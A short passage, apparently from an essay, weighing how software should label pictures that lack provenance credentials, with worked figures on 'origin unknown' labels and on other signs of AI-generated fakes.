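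If the software shows nothing on unmarked pictures, it avoids the false warnings, but viewers may assume that the pictures have passed a check. A neutral label such as "origin unknown" might prevent this, much as the "Verified" label did for headlines by making it clear which ones nobody had checked. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar label, such as "human-made", on pictures. But people may soon stop noticing a label that appears on 89% of what they see, and the 50 pictures with camera credentials may be too few for anyone to learn what the others lack.

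The software could instead look for other evidence, such as signs of AI in the pixels, an earlier copy of the picture elsewhere, or an account created yesterday. It might then warn about 30 of the 890 pictures and catch six of the ten fakes, which would be far more useful. But those warnings would depend on how good the other evidence is, because all 890 pictures lack the mark.
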